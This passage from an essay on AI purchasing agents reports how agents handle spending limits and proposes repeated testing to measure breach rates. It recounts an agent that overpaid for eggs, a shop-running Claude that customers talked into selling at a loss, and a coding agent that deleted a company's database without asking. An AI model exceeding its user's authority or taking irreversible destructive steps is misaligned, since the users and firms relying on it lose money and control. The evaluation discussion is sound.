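Published rules are useful to the firm only if agents follow them. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, but these cover only text interactions. OpenAI was testing agentic behaviour internally and planned to extend the public tests. A firm choosing a purchasing agent therefore couldn't look up how often the agent breaks a spending limit when prices rise.

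Two weeks after OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* described an informal trial in which he let it handle everyday tasks. *AI Agents and the Law* recounts that it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The paper treats this as a real case of an agent exceeding its user's wishes and bases its bird-flu example on it. One purchase by one user can't show whether the agent misread its authority or whether it would have respected a stated limit of, for example, $10.

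Anthropic ran a longer trial in 2025, in which Claude managed a small office shop. Desai and Riedl cite press reports that people persuaded it to sell items at a loss and that it began hoarding tungsten cubes. It also turned down an offer at a markup of 567%, the equivalent of refusing $100 for something that costs $15. Although the trial wasn't designed around events like a flood or a broken spending limit, an unexpected offer is also a change in circumstances. Claude had the discretion to accept this one but didn't, and it gave in to customers when it should have refused. These mistakes are a reason not to let an agent rely on its own estimate of what a deal is worth, although newer models have replaced the one Anthropic used.

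The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database is a worse example, because it ran into an obstacle and took an irreversible step without asking. But that was one accident at one company, and nobody knows how many similar obstacles agents have handled well.

A tester could find out whether agents stop, ask or buy by giving the same order many times and changing one thing at a time: the new price, whether there is a stated limit, and whether anyone answers. A small number of runs can miss rare breaches. If an agent breaks its limit in 2% of disrupted orders, a tester who tries 20 has about a 67% chance of seeing no breach. A provider with 200 disrupted orders a year would have about four breaches, which could cost its customers $120,000 at $30,000 each.
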